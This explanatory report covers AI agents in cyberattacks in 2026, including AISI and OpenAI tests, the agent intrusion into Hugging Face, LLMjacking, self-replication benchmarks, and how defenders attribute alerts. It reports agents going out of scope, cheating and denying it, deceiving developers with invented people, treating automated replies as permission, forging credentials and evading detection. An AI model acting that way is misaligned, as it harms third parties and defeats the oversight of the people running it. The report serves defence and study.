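In all three studies, a capable model with a simple harness was hard to beat on short tasks. However, Peng and colleagues took their challenges from the same collection as Bouchari and colleagues, so the agreement between those two studies is weaker evidence than it seems. All three studies used models much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. None tested a long intrusion across many machines, where a team should help most because a password stolen by one agent can save another hours of work.

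### Skill and willingness

All of these tests tell the agent to attack, so they measure skill, which is whether it can complete an assigned attack. They don't measure willingness, which is whether it will attack something nobody told it to. An agent's skill may not indicate how often it will try to attack other targets.

In July, AISI measured agents' willingness to cheat by counting how often they did something forbidden or out of scope to reach their goal in its cyber tests. Every model cheated sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), with GPT-5.6 Sol attempting it in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often didn't admit to cheating.

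In September AISI published a test of a more serious kind of behaviour, using a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave agents a security task in a simulated environment that also contained targets outside the task. It recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people will use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Among other things, Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

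AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Help Net Security's headline fits these later runs best. The 29.2% is not the rate at which Astra disobeyed an explicit limit.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's set-up didn't include a person who could answer "no", which might have stopped some of these attacks.

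The 29.2% also mixes willingness with skill, because it counts only completed attacks. An agent that tries in 60% of runs and succeeds half the time gets the same score as one that tries in 30% and always succeeds. Astra was far more skilled than Sol at Zero Energy, so some of the gap between them may come from Sol attempting attacks and failing. But AISI found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation.

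Both of the usual doubts about laboratory results apply here. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks. Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated, which could have made it more careful because it was being tested, or less careful because nobody would be hurt. AISI says only that it is "possible" Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

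OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The tests included a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which checks whether an agent goes out of bounds when its task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a second-hand account, Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

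Both sets of results could be accurate, because the agents had different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack before it released Astra and may have trained the model to avoid that failure. AISI's test also drew on earlier incidents but offered a different opportunity. A model's tendency to attack may therefore vary widely between situations, and AISI warns that tests based on past incidents can miss failures that no earlier model has shown.

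## Threat models for agent-run attacks

A threat model describes who might attack, with what means, by which steps and to what end. Companies use threat models to decide which attacks to prepare for first. Three threat models cover the agent-run attacks reported so far. In the first, a skilled group uses agents to do more. In the second, a less skilled attacker rents or copies a framework. In the third, a company's own agents act as unintended insiders. A fourth covers a kind of attack that nobody has yet seen, in which agents keep themselves running and spread without an operator.

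All four depend on the same six conditions. The agents need a goal that leads them to attack, access to the target, and computing power, including a model to call. They have to be reliable enough to finish. They need persistence, the ability to carry on or return after an interruption. They also have to escape detection long enough to reach the goal.

### Skilled groups

GTG-1002 met all six conditions in 2025, although its operators had to check Claude's results because it was unreliable. Google reported another case in May 2026, in which a suspected China-linked group used HexStrike AI and a second multi-agent framework against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group connected HexStrike to a memory system that kept a map of the systems it could attack, and the agent used the map to choose its next tool. Google doesn't say whether either attack succeeded.

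Agents also help skilled groups prepare attacks. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

Noisy agents are less useful to a group that wants to stay inside a ministry's network for months. According to TechRadar, Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these systems selectively, because invented details and noisy tools make them less reliable. Costello told Information Age that government-backed groups still have an edge in long, targeted operations. Such a group might let agents search widely for a way in, then have people take over in the most valuable networks. GTG-1002 may have worked like this, since it seems to have passed some access to other teams for longer-term spying.

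### Less skilled attackers

The best evidence for this model is a campaign that ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal, whom Amazon considers unsophisticated, using several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. The attacker looked for management ports left open to the internet and accounts with weak passwords and no second login step. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls.

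The attacker therefore gained more in volume than in expertise from AI. Larkfield Freight could have kept the attacker out with a strong password and a second login step.

Downloadable frameworks give such attackers ready-made tools for more of an intrusion. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attacks with AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX. The security company Arctic Wolf found that attackers used AntiFox to examine compromised systems, search for passwords and explore victims' cloud accounts. But somebody may have done the hardest part, gaining access, before the agents began. In some cases the attackers had already broken into a web server by a route Arctic Wolf couldn't identify, and in others they started with working cloud credentials obtained elsewhere.

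According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and that even small groups can run several campaigns at once. This is a reasonable inference from what the software does, but it is harder to confirm from the cases, because two of the best-known users, Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, are aligned with the Chinese state and probably not beginners. The FBI's alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, as Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* points out, so it adds little independent evidence.

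### Unintended insiders

An insider agent starts with access that somebody gave it. OpenAI's agents had a login to the software repository before they attacked anything, and OpenAI paid for their computing power. Only the goal of breaking in was unintended, and it developed when doing so looked like a way to complete a task.

An agent can attempt an attack even when its task doesn't involve hacking. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The spreadsheet referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. After reasoning about the problem at length, it tried to exploit the repository to get online, and failed. Many office tasks contain a broken link or a missing permission, so this case is more relevant to an ordinary company than the attack on Hugging Face.

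Still, the agents in the known real intrusions belonged to AI developers and a government testing body, and most of them ran without the usual safeguards. The evidence about ordinary companies comes from simulations such as Irregular's test of office agents. OpenAI found that its commercial harness and instructions can make attacks more than 100 times less likely, which is reassuring because a company like Larkfield would normally buy its agents with those protections. But the reduction applies to each run, and businesses run far more agents than a test does. A company that builds its own harness may also leave the protections out.

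### Stolen access to AI services

Computing power costs outside attackers money. Google's analysts call the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers to attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security. Many attackers avoid this cost by stealing access to AI services, which the industry calls LLMjacking. If one of Larkfield's programmers leaves the key to an AI service in public code, anyone who finds it can run agents on the company's account at its expense.

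Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026, and Help Net Security reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. In the worst cases, charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In one incident, a network of hijacked machines made millions of requests in about 24 hours. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May in which an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

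Some thieves also take over computing power. SecurityBrief US describes an intrusion in which the attacker used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and started new machines. The attacker also tried to raise the account's quota of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

Criminals sell stolen access to AI services. Cohen and Fogel (*Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, 2026) traced one marketplace after their decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. It sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price (Techzine, *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*). By November, Google had found underground shops charging between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens.

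At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for an attempt at The Last Ones would cost between $10 and $2,500. The cheapest tokens probably come from weaker models. One shop charged five times as much once a prompt passed 100,000 tokens, which would add a lot to the cost of running agents, because their prompts include a record that grows with every step.

People steal AI access for the same reasons that others buy it, and running attacks is only one of them, so the losses don't measure how much of the stolen access is used for hacking. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an access key to see what thieves would do with it. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the thieves sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, the vast majority for sexual role-play with chatbots.

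By October 2026, attackers in the largest ARTEX campaign that Amazon saw were using stolen access to steal more. Their agents tested each stolen key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which the attackers used to search for more keys.

Attacks on Amazon's decoys also show growing interest in AI systems. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit flaws in AI tools rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against all other technologies rose by 80%. One persistent campaign can make many attempts, so the number of attackers may have grown much less.

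### When a provider closes the accounts

If a model provider closes an agent's account, the harness can finish the command it is running, but it has no model to choose the next one. The agent's notes and any access it has already gained may remain. An operator can resume the attack by connecting another account, so the closure may delay the attack by only a few minutes.

Attackers prepare for account closures. Google found one China-linked group trying to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them, which would give the group a supply of disposable accounts. Another group used software that combines many accounts from several providers into a single connection, so that when one provider closes an account, requests can go through the remaining accounts.

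PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini chooses where to tap or swipe. It is built to survive the loss of its Gemini API key, which the operator can replace remotely without reinstalling the program. Google disabled the assets connected with this activity, which shows that a provider can still disrupt such an operation if it finds more than one key.

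An operation that runs on stolen keys has to replace them as fast as it loses them. Suppose the computing power from one key lets agents find f new working keys a day, and a key lasts L days before somebody cancels it. On average, each key leads to R = f × L replacements. The pool grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

If f is 0.3 and keys last five days, R is 1.5 and the operation expands. If owners and providers cancel keys after two days, R falls to 0.6 and the pool of keys shrinks, even though f hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and Amazon hasn't published the figures needed for a real estimate. The ARTEX campaign lasted about a month, so its agents may have kept R near or above 1, or its operators may have added keys of their own. As agents use up the easiest targets, f should fall.

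Defenses that rely on closing an attacker's account don't work against attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because they don't need an account. What these attackers can do depends on how much hardware they can afford and how good the model is.

### Agents without an operator

The ARTEX campaign, which Amazon called "self-sustaining", was so only in its funding. According to Cybernews, people told the agents which countries to target and in what order, to prefer business sites to personal projects, and to avoid mainland China and government websites. Without those people, the agents might have kept stealing keys for a while, but there is no evidence in the reports that they could have moved to new machines after losing the ones they ran on.

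An agent could copy itself in two ways. If it uses a commercial model, it needs to copy only its harness, instructions and a working API key, which are all small. The provider can still cut it off, however. If it copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it no longer needs a provider, but every copy needs a powerful machine. The weights of a closed model would be hard to steal, but anyone can download those of an open one.

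The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers RepliBench, a set of tasks that test the skills an agent needs to copy itself to other machines. The tasks fall into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, starting copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running. In one of the hardest tasks, an agent has to install a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

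The first five models tested for self-replication could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and similar services require, and setting up copies that would keep running. The testers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. The AI Security Institute later found that several of the necessary skills were improving, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the improvement as fast.

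The institute cautions that success in these tests doesn't mean a model could replicate under real-world conditions. It ran the tests in a sandbox and, where possible, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers. A real cloud provider can question a payment or shut down a machine that behaves oddly, and an agent trying to survive for months would face such interruptions repeatedly. The institute also told the models to replicate, so these tests, like the hacking tests, measure skill and give little evidence of whether an agent would try to replicate unasked.

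On 3 December 2026, Amazon described an attacker that had broken into one of its decoys, a fake server of the kind that connects AI models to tools. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. According to Clubic, the attacker took less than a second to pick out the tool that offered cloud credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, asked for a key to Amazon's AI service and tried five ways of removing the fake data, changing its method after each failure.

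The agent on the decoy tried to get lasting access and a supply of AI, both of which a self-sustaining agent would need. It isn't known to have tried to copy itself, and somebody had presumably started it. Another ARTEX campaign used live deepfakes against the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Checks of this kind stopped the models in RepliBench. Human operators ran that campaign too, and Cybernews doesn't report that it succeeded.

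OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves and left behind a stolen key that later agents used. That is a form of persistence, but the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could end their runs. It had shut down the main model's family by the end of July.

### The conditions compared

In the table, "observed" means a real attacker or a developer's agents met the condition outside a simulation. This includes cases where the attacker mistook a decoy for a real system.

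| Condition | Skilled group | Less skilled attacker | Unintended insider | Agents without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Observed: people set it | Observed: people set it | Observed at AI developers; tests only at ordinary companies | Not shown |
| Access | Observed | Observed, mainly against weak targets | Observed | Observed only with an operator |
| Computing power | Observed | Observed, often cheap or stolen | Observed: the developer pays | Stolen AI access observed with an operator; running copies of itself in tests only |
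| Reliability | Observed, with people checking results | Observed against weak targets | Observed at Hugging Face | Not shown over long periods |
| Persistence | Observed | Observed over weeks | Observed | Tests only, for parts of the process |
| Escape from detection | Observed for days | Observed for hours to weeks | Observed: about 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach | Not shown |

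An attack must meet all six conditions at once. GTG-1002's campaign, the firewall intrusions and the attack on Hugging Face each did, but no known attack has done so without an operator or a developer keeping the agents supplied. The "observed" entries in the last column come from different attacks. Somebody could combine those parts, but the parts would have to work together for much longer than any agent has managed alone.

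### OpenAI's warning about collectives

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack warns that criminals and states may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives". It argues that agents can pursue many routes at once, share what they find, and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately, while human attackers need direction, have limited attention and tend to follow one plan at a time. OpenAI calls attacks by these collectives a credible near-term threat to companies and expects them to be more sophisticated than the one in July.

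The July attack had advantages that a criminal would struggle to match. An unreleased model ran most of the agents, OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells to customers. The wider test also involved tens of thousands of agents.

A smaller budget matters more when the decisive discovery is rare. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in, a thousand independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, while 20 have a 2% chance. If each agent's chance is 1 in 20, 20 agents are enough for a 64% chance. A criminal with 20 agents would therefore do better to attack easier targets and, unlike OpenAI's agents, can choose them from the whole internet. The gap is also smaller than this calculation implies, because a thousand copies of one model tend to try the same approaches.

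An attacker's budget may matter less than the quality of the model. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so $100,000 worth of stolen access would pay for about 600 such runs. The thief would have to use the access before the owner noticed, and would still face the provider's filters.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction offers little protection against a criminal, who replaces OpenAI's harness and instructions and orders the attack. The remaining safeguards are the filters, the risk that the provider closes the account, and the model's refusals, which ARTEX's users mostly avoided.

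Criminals would have some advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked. Those agents spent much of their effort trying to fool a judge that wasn't running, which a clear goal would have prevented. They also had to improvise a message board, whereas Cairn comes with one.

The NorForge case shows that criminals already use cooperating agents, but those agents targeted many separate sites. Nobody has documented a criminal's agents finding new flaws in one company's systems and then spreading through its internal network, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI's general warning is therefore well supported, but its claim that the coming attacks "will be more sophisticated" is a forecast. OpenAI also recommends that companies use more AI for defence, and it has a commercial interest in selling them that AI.

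### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that agents mostly exploit old weaknesses. Google agrees that the mechanics of intrusions haven't changed, and one attacker got into 600 firewalls without exploiting a flaw in them. On this view, companies should follow long-standing security advice to install updates, use strong logins and close off access that isn't needed.

That advice is sound, but agents leave less time to follow it. In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. TechRadar reports that one campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and compile a list of targets. The attacker went from initial access to controlling a victim's network within minutes. A company that installs updates monthly would have had no protection.

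Some of the weaknesses are also new. In May, Google identified a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second login step, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google concluded with high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. It inferred this from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score, so the evidence is weaker than a record of the model's work would be. Such records do survive for OpenAI's agents, which found several new flaws in July.

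Noise is another reason for doubt. The ARTEX agents that Amazon caught sent parts of their own operating memory to its decoys, a mistake a careful human intruder would be unlikely to make. But a noisy attack can still succeed, as the one on ConnectWise's customers did. Noise hinders spies, who need to stay in a network for months, more than thieves, who can steal a customer list and leave the same night.

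Sceptics are right that people still choose the targets in nearly all criminal cases. Defenders can infer something about motives from this, but human choice does little to limit the number of targets. The operators of the ARTEX campaign could name a country and leave the agents to find vulnerable sites there. The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon warns that the agents didn't necessarily breach them all. The unintended insiders are the exception to human targeting, since nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

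Defenders also use AI agents. Google says its Big Sleep agent helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use, which let the company stop them, and its CodeMender agent writes fixes. OpenAI advises companies to have agents attack their own systems continuously to find new mistakes before intruders do. Neither company's account shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

The benefit will probably be uneven. A large software company can find and fix a flaw in its own code within days, but the fix protects Larkfield only once someone there installs it. Until then, attackers can use a tool like exploit_agent to work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it.

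## How defenders tell internal from external activity

An alert at Larkfield Freight could mean that an outsider has broken in or that one of the company's own agents has acted outside its assigned task. If it were an outsider, Larkfield would cancel stolen credentials, look for any other access the attacker had kept, and perhaps call the police. If it were its own agent, Larkfield could stop it within minutes, but might then have to warn other companies whose systems the agent had reached.

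Security staff use "internal" and "external" in two senses. The words can describe where activity takes place, either inside the organisation's network or at its boundary with the internet. They can also describe where it originates, either with the organisation's own staff, software and agents or with somebody else. An attacker who logs in to the network with an employee's stolen password is internal in the first sense but external in the second.

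| Origin | Runs at the network boundary | Runs inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff, software or agents | OpenAI's test agents reach a public website on 8 July 2026 | OpenAI's test agents scan its research network in late June |
| An outsider | A criminal tries weak passwords on firewalls in over 55 countries | An attacker sets up agents in a victim's cloud and steals other companies' credentials from there |

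The Hugging Face attack belongs in a different cell for each company. Hugging Face saw an outsider working inside its network, while for OpenAI the same activity came from its own agents and had crossed its boundary.

From here on, "internal" and "external" refer to where activity originates. Internal activity can still be unauthorised, which is easy to overlook when an alert turns out to come from a colleague's project.

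### Which identity acted

Suppose a Larkfield finance clerk's account copies the whole customer table from the billing database at 02:10 on a Saturday. The log records the clerk's credential but not who used it, which could have been the clerk, an agent working for her, or a thief.

An attacker stole a credential from METR, the research organisation that investigated OpenAI's agents. According to Biometric Update, the attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent, got the agent to reveal the key to its AI service, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the stolen credits were worth about $600,000. The requests would have appeared to the AI provider to come from METR.

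Shared accounts cause a different problem, because the log may correctly show that activity was internal but not who was responsible. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same login to the software repository. If one of them misused it, investigators couldn't tell from the account name which agent, or even which test, to stop.

An attacker who steals a signing key can also make new credentials that a system accepts as genuine, as OpenAI's agents did. Investigators can detect some of these forgeries by comparing the credentials in use with a list of those the organisation has issued. A working credential that is missing from the list is strong evidence of forgery, provided the list is complete.

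### From which machine, and over which path

The clerk's account might be acting from her own laptop, from Larkfield's file server or from a computer nobody recognises. An unknown computer is suspicious, but an attacker may also control a familiar one. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' commands ran on the company's own worker machines, which were also processing datasets as normal.

Outside machines can also acquire an internal identity. Hugging Face used software from the company Tailscale to join its computers into a private network. Tailscale (2026) explains that the agents stole a reusable key and used it to enrol 181 outside machines in that network. Each received the label and access rights that Hugging Face gives its machines for automated software testing. Such testing often creates and discards machines, so new ones with this label may not have looked unusual. Comparing the enrolled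 machines with a list of those Hugging Face had started itself could have exposed the outside ones.

A machine's address usually identifies its owner or hosting company, which may have nothing to do with the attack. For example, early reports said the agents had accessed Modal's systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face then updated its account to clarify that only a Modal customer's program was involved.

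The victims of the six-hour credential theft that Mandiant investigated had the same problem, because the attacker worked from another organisation's network addresses. That organisation was better placed to notice the attack, since it could ask why its servers were contacting companies it had no business with.

An attacker can run the AI model on the victim's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by an alleged China-linked group that installed open-weight models inside compromised cloud accounts, where commercial AI providers could not see them. A company that runs its own models could easily mistake this activity for an employee's work.

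The destination of traffic can also mislead defenders. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the agents received the results of their commands through the company's own public service. A worker sending data there would look much less suspicious than one contacting an unknown server.

Activity can reach outside systems even when web access is blocked. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the example of ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked ordinary web connections but still allowed lookups of internet addresses. Researchers at the security company Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

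Defenders can get around some of these problems by recording connections at both ends. The agents suppressed the logs on the machines they enrolled in Hugging Face's network, but Tailscale points out that the machines they connected to could still record the traffic. A connection logged at only one end is a reason to investigate. This only works if the organisation has switched on these logs and a person or program compares them promptly.

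### At what time

Activity at two in the morning is unusual for a clerk's account but means very little for an agent or a scheduled program, so timing is becoming less useful for telling insiders from outsiders as companies give more night work to software.

The day of the week affects how long an intruder has before anyone responds. OpenAI's three main alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all fell on weekends. So did most of the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents first ran a command on a Saturday. They went from that foothold to full control of a machine in 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some signals took longer before.

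The order of events is often more informative than the time of day. If a clerk's password appears in a leaked file at 01:40 and her account becomes active at 02:10 after a week of silence, an intruder is much more likely to be using it. Exact times also let two organisations match their records, as long as their clocks agree.

### Whether an approved task accounts for it

Larkfield might be moving to a new billing system, and the clerk's manager might have asked an agent to copy the customer table overnight. An investigator who finds that request can explain the account, the machine and the hour.

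But the request has to cover what the agent did. Permission to copy the table doesn't include searching the file server for an administrator's password when the copy fails. Sophos' *when the attacker is an ai agent* points out that OpenAI had authorised a test in a sandbox, not an intrusion at another company.

Investigators also need to confirm the request, either in a record the agent can't edit or with the person who made it. GTG-1002's operators persuaded Claude with a false story about authorised testing, and an attacker could tell an analyst the same story.

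Careful behaviour does not prove that an agent has permission to act. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, told Forlini that whenever the agent called a cloud function that could destroy something, it asked the system only to simulate the result. A responsible engineer checking a planned change would do the same.

These signals are more useful together. A thief with the clerk's password can match one or two of them, but will find it harder to use her account from her laptop for a purpose her manager confirms. Intruders using stolen credentials or hijacked machines often have no assigned task for a manager to confirm. An organisation's own misbehaving agent usually has one, so defenders have to compare its actions with the limits of that task.

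### The Hugging Face case from both sides

In June and July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated part of the same problem without knowing it. SANS ISC says their public accounts describe one intrusion "from opposite ends". The first alert came two weeks before the break-in.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning leads to an ExploitGym test, which staff leave running | |
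| 5 July | An alert after the repository fails leads staff to an administrator-level compromise | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in, and the company detects them and locks them out |
| 16 July | | Publishes a report of an attack by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual use of identity systems has no apparent link to Hugging Face | |
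| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin stopping the active ExploitGym tests | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in a storage account and contacts the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them and reports other matches |
| 21 July | Says publicly that its models were responsible | |

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym test. They should then have asked whether the test allowed the agents to use the repository as a stepping stone into the network, but they let the activity continue. They treated the alert as explained once they had found its source, although nobody had approved what the agents were doing.

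The staff couldn't have known that the agents would later enter another company, and some hostile-looking traffic was normal because ExploitGym is a hacking test. This makes the decision easier to understand, but "it's a test" is a dangerous explanation because staff could have used it for almost anything the agents did next.

Hugging Face was also right, from its side, to treat the intruder as an outsider. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found the attack by using language models to sort security signals and then connecting the ones that seemed related. It recognised that an agent framework was involved, but didn't know which model the framework was using, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. The disclosure doesn't mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model.

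OpenAI contacted Hugging Face soon afterwards as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had taken its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, while OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July. The two companies were in contact at least three days before they realised they were investigating the same incident, because OpenAI's question gave neither of them a reason to compare technical traces.

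The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but the investigation led staff to an earlier test run, and from there to the outside storage account where agents had kept tools and stolen data. The files included the Hugging Face credentials. Without the attacks of 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the break-in to its agents.

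### How the two investigations met

OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It had also seen the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's software repository.

The hostname points to OpenAI much more directly than the other two matches, but an outsider who had first broken into OpenAI could also have left that trace at Hugging Face. Two different attackers can find the same credential if its owner has left it in public. The storage account's login had leaked online, so a stranger could have used it.

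Together, they made it very likely that the two incidents were connected, but they didn't show whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim. OpenAI's records of its agents could settle this, because they contained the agents' reasoning and the actions that followed. Within a day, OpenAI was confident enough to say publicly that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's own logs also covered too little to reconstruct the whole attack. Schneier quotes the company's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs, while fighting off the attack, from the outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these with its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it sorted into roughly 6,280 groups. Defenders can't rely on getting such logs, since an attacker's base may be out of reach or already wiped.

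Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not who had sent it. OpenAI had evidence of where the activity came from but hadn't recognised its importance.

### A developer that traced its own agents

A developer can sometimes trace intrusions to its own model without outside help. Anthropic found Claude's intrusions at three organisations by reviewing its test runs, and nobody outside the company had to supply a matching credential. Two of the victims hadn't noticed anything, so an investigation could hardly have started from their logs.

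OpenAI's case shows only that a developer with complete records may be able to establish that its agents attacked someone, if it looks. A victim generally can't identify the developer from its own logs, and may not know it was attacked. Working out the damage still requires the victim's logs, because an agent's record shows what it tried and saw, while other changes may be visible only on the victim's systems.

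thezvi notes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic began checking only after OpenAI's incidents became public. OpenAI's disclosure had followed Hugging Face's. Anthropic traced the activity without a victim's records, but it might not have searched without OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight and now knows what to search for. The 27 June alert also reached people, but the test continued.

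When a criminal attacks with a model running on his own hardware, no developer has a record that could settle the question, so the victim has to combine its own logs with those of cloud companies, internet providers and other victims. Even when a developer knows what happened, its warning has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal sat in a public inbox for about 36 hours.

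### Why most alerts are false

OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and misjudged it. More often, defenders get so many harmless alerts that they can't examine the real ones in time.

Suppose the systems of Larkfield, a fictional organization, record one million events in a day, ten of them hostile. Its detection software flags 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

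- Hostile events flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless events flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

The software is very accurate on each event, but hostile events are so rare that about 99 of every 100 alerts are false. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take one analyst about 168 hours, or ten analysts almost 17 hours. Even with ten analysts, that is more than three times as long as OpenAI's agents took to get from a foothold to full control of a machine at Hugging Face.

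Catching more hostile events would, by itself, barely raise the share of alerts that are true. Even if the software caught every hostile event, that share would still be about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

Larkfield could also require a second signal, such as a check on whether an approved task explains the activity. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the hostile events that the software flagged and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 9 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain. Hugging Face similarly connected signals instead of judging each one separately. The gain depends on the software and the check making different mistakes. If both react to the same unusual but harmless job, the check adds very little.

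Ten hostile events is a low number for an attack by noisy agents. The agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions, which gives a defender many more chances to notice something. But most of those actions failed, and each one may look trivial. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's comment that the route that worked was hidden among thousands that didn't. Defenders can therefore detect a noisy attack more easily, but have more trouble identifying which part of it to stop first.

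### When the company's own agents look like attackers

OpenAI recommends that companies use agents to test their own defences continuously. These agents scan networks, try passwords and explore internal systems. This activity looks the same as an attack to detection software.

Suppose Larkfield's testing agents add 2,000 such events to the invented day, and the software flags 99% of them. Alerts rise from about 1,010 to 2,990, but still only about 10 involve an outsider, so the share that reveal a real intruder falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

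Ignoring every alert from the testing agents' accounts would remove nearly all the extra work, but an intruder who stole one of those accounts could then move around unnoticed. Larkfield would also miss a testing agent that left its assigned systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face.

A safer filter would suppress an alert only if the agent, machine, target and time all matched an approved test. If Larkfield has approved a test of its booking site from 22:00 to 02:00, the filter might ignore alerts triggered by the approved agent, working from the approved machine, against that site during those hours. A scan of the billing database by the same agent would still alert an analyst. An intruder who had stolen the agent's account could hide only by attacking the booking site during the test.

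Someone has to keep the list of approved tests accurate, which is difficult because testing agents are useful partly for trying things nobody planned. A very narrow list would trigger alerts about legitimate work, but making it too broad would have the same effect as ignoring the testing agents' accounts.

Under OpenAI's new rules for monitoring agents' reasoning, teams paged about a serious alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

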